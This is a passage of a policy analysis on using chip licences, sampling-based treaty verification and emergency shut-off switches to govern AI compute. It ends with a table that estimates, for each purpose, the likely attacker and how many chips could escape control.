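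Using licences to keep smuggled chips from running is much more demanding. If licences locked 97.5% of Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled chips, the remaining 16,500 would match the number of H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3. A single buyer would have to collect them all, and the cluster would be small by 2026 standards, but it could still do serious work. A government that only wanted to make smuggling less profitable could tolerate more chips escaping the locks.

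For a treaty, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sets the goal of verifying that "not many" advanced chips are in use at undeclared sites and not many declared chips lack the required features. If a country has a million chips and other countries worry about hidden projects with 10,000, "not many" means less than 1%. Random sampling could reveal whether 1% of the declared chips were altered, but inspectors can't sample chips at a site they don't know exists, so they would also have to trace chips from the factory onwards.

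An emergency shut-off leaves the least room for failure, though how much depends on the emergency. Petrie argues that off-switches would be especially valuable if the risks from AI changed quickly. Suppose a training run on 100,000 chips has three months left when the authorities decide to stop it. If the switch works on 90% of the chips, the other 10,000 would need about 30 months to finish the run, which gives people time to find them. But if the danger comes from a finished model that fits on one eight-chip server, the owner needs to keep only 8 of the 100,000 chips working, or 0.008%.

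A fast shut-off also needs short licences. With 90-day licences, some chips could run for another three months after the issuer stopped issuing renewals. One-hour licences would solve this, but an hour-long outage at the issuer would also stop every compliant data centre.

The shares in this table are rough judgements based on these examples.

| Purpose | Likely attacker | Share of chips that may be lost | Is detection enough? |
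|---|---|---|---|
| Finding smuggled chips | Shell companies, resellers and dishonest employees of suppliers | About half of the smuggled chips | Yes, if someone investigates and stops the next sale |
| Enforcing export licences | Companies that have bought smuggled chips, possibly with a state's help | A few per cent of the smuggled chips | Only while the chips or the people responsible are within reach |
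| Verifying a treaty | A government that has signed it | About 1% of the country's chips | Yes, if it comes early enough for other governments to respond |
| Emergency shut-off of a training run | The company or government running it | About 10% of the chips in the run | No, but it helps to find the chips that are still running |
| Emergency shut-off of a finished model | Anyone with a copy of the model and a suitable server | Almost none | No |
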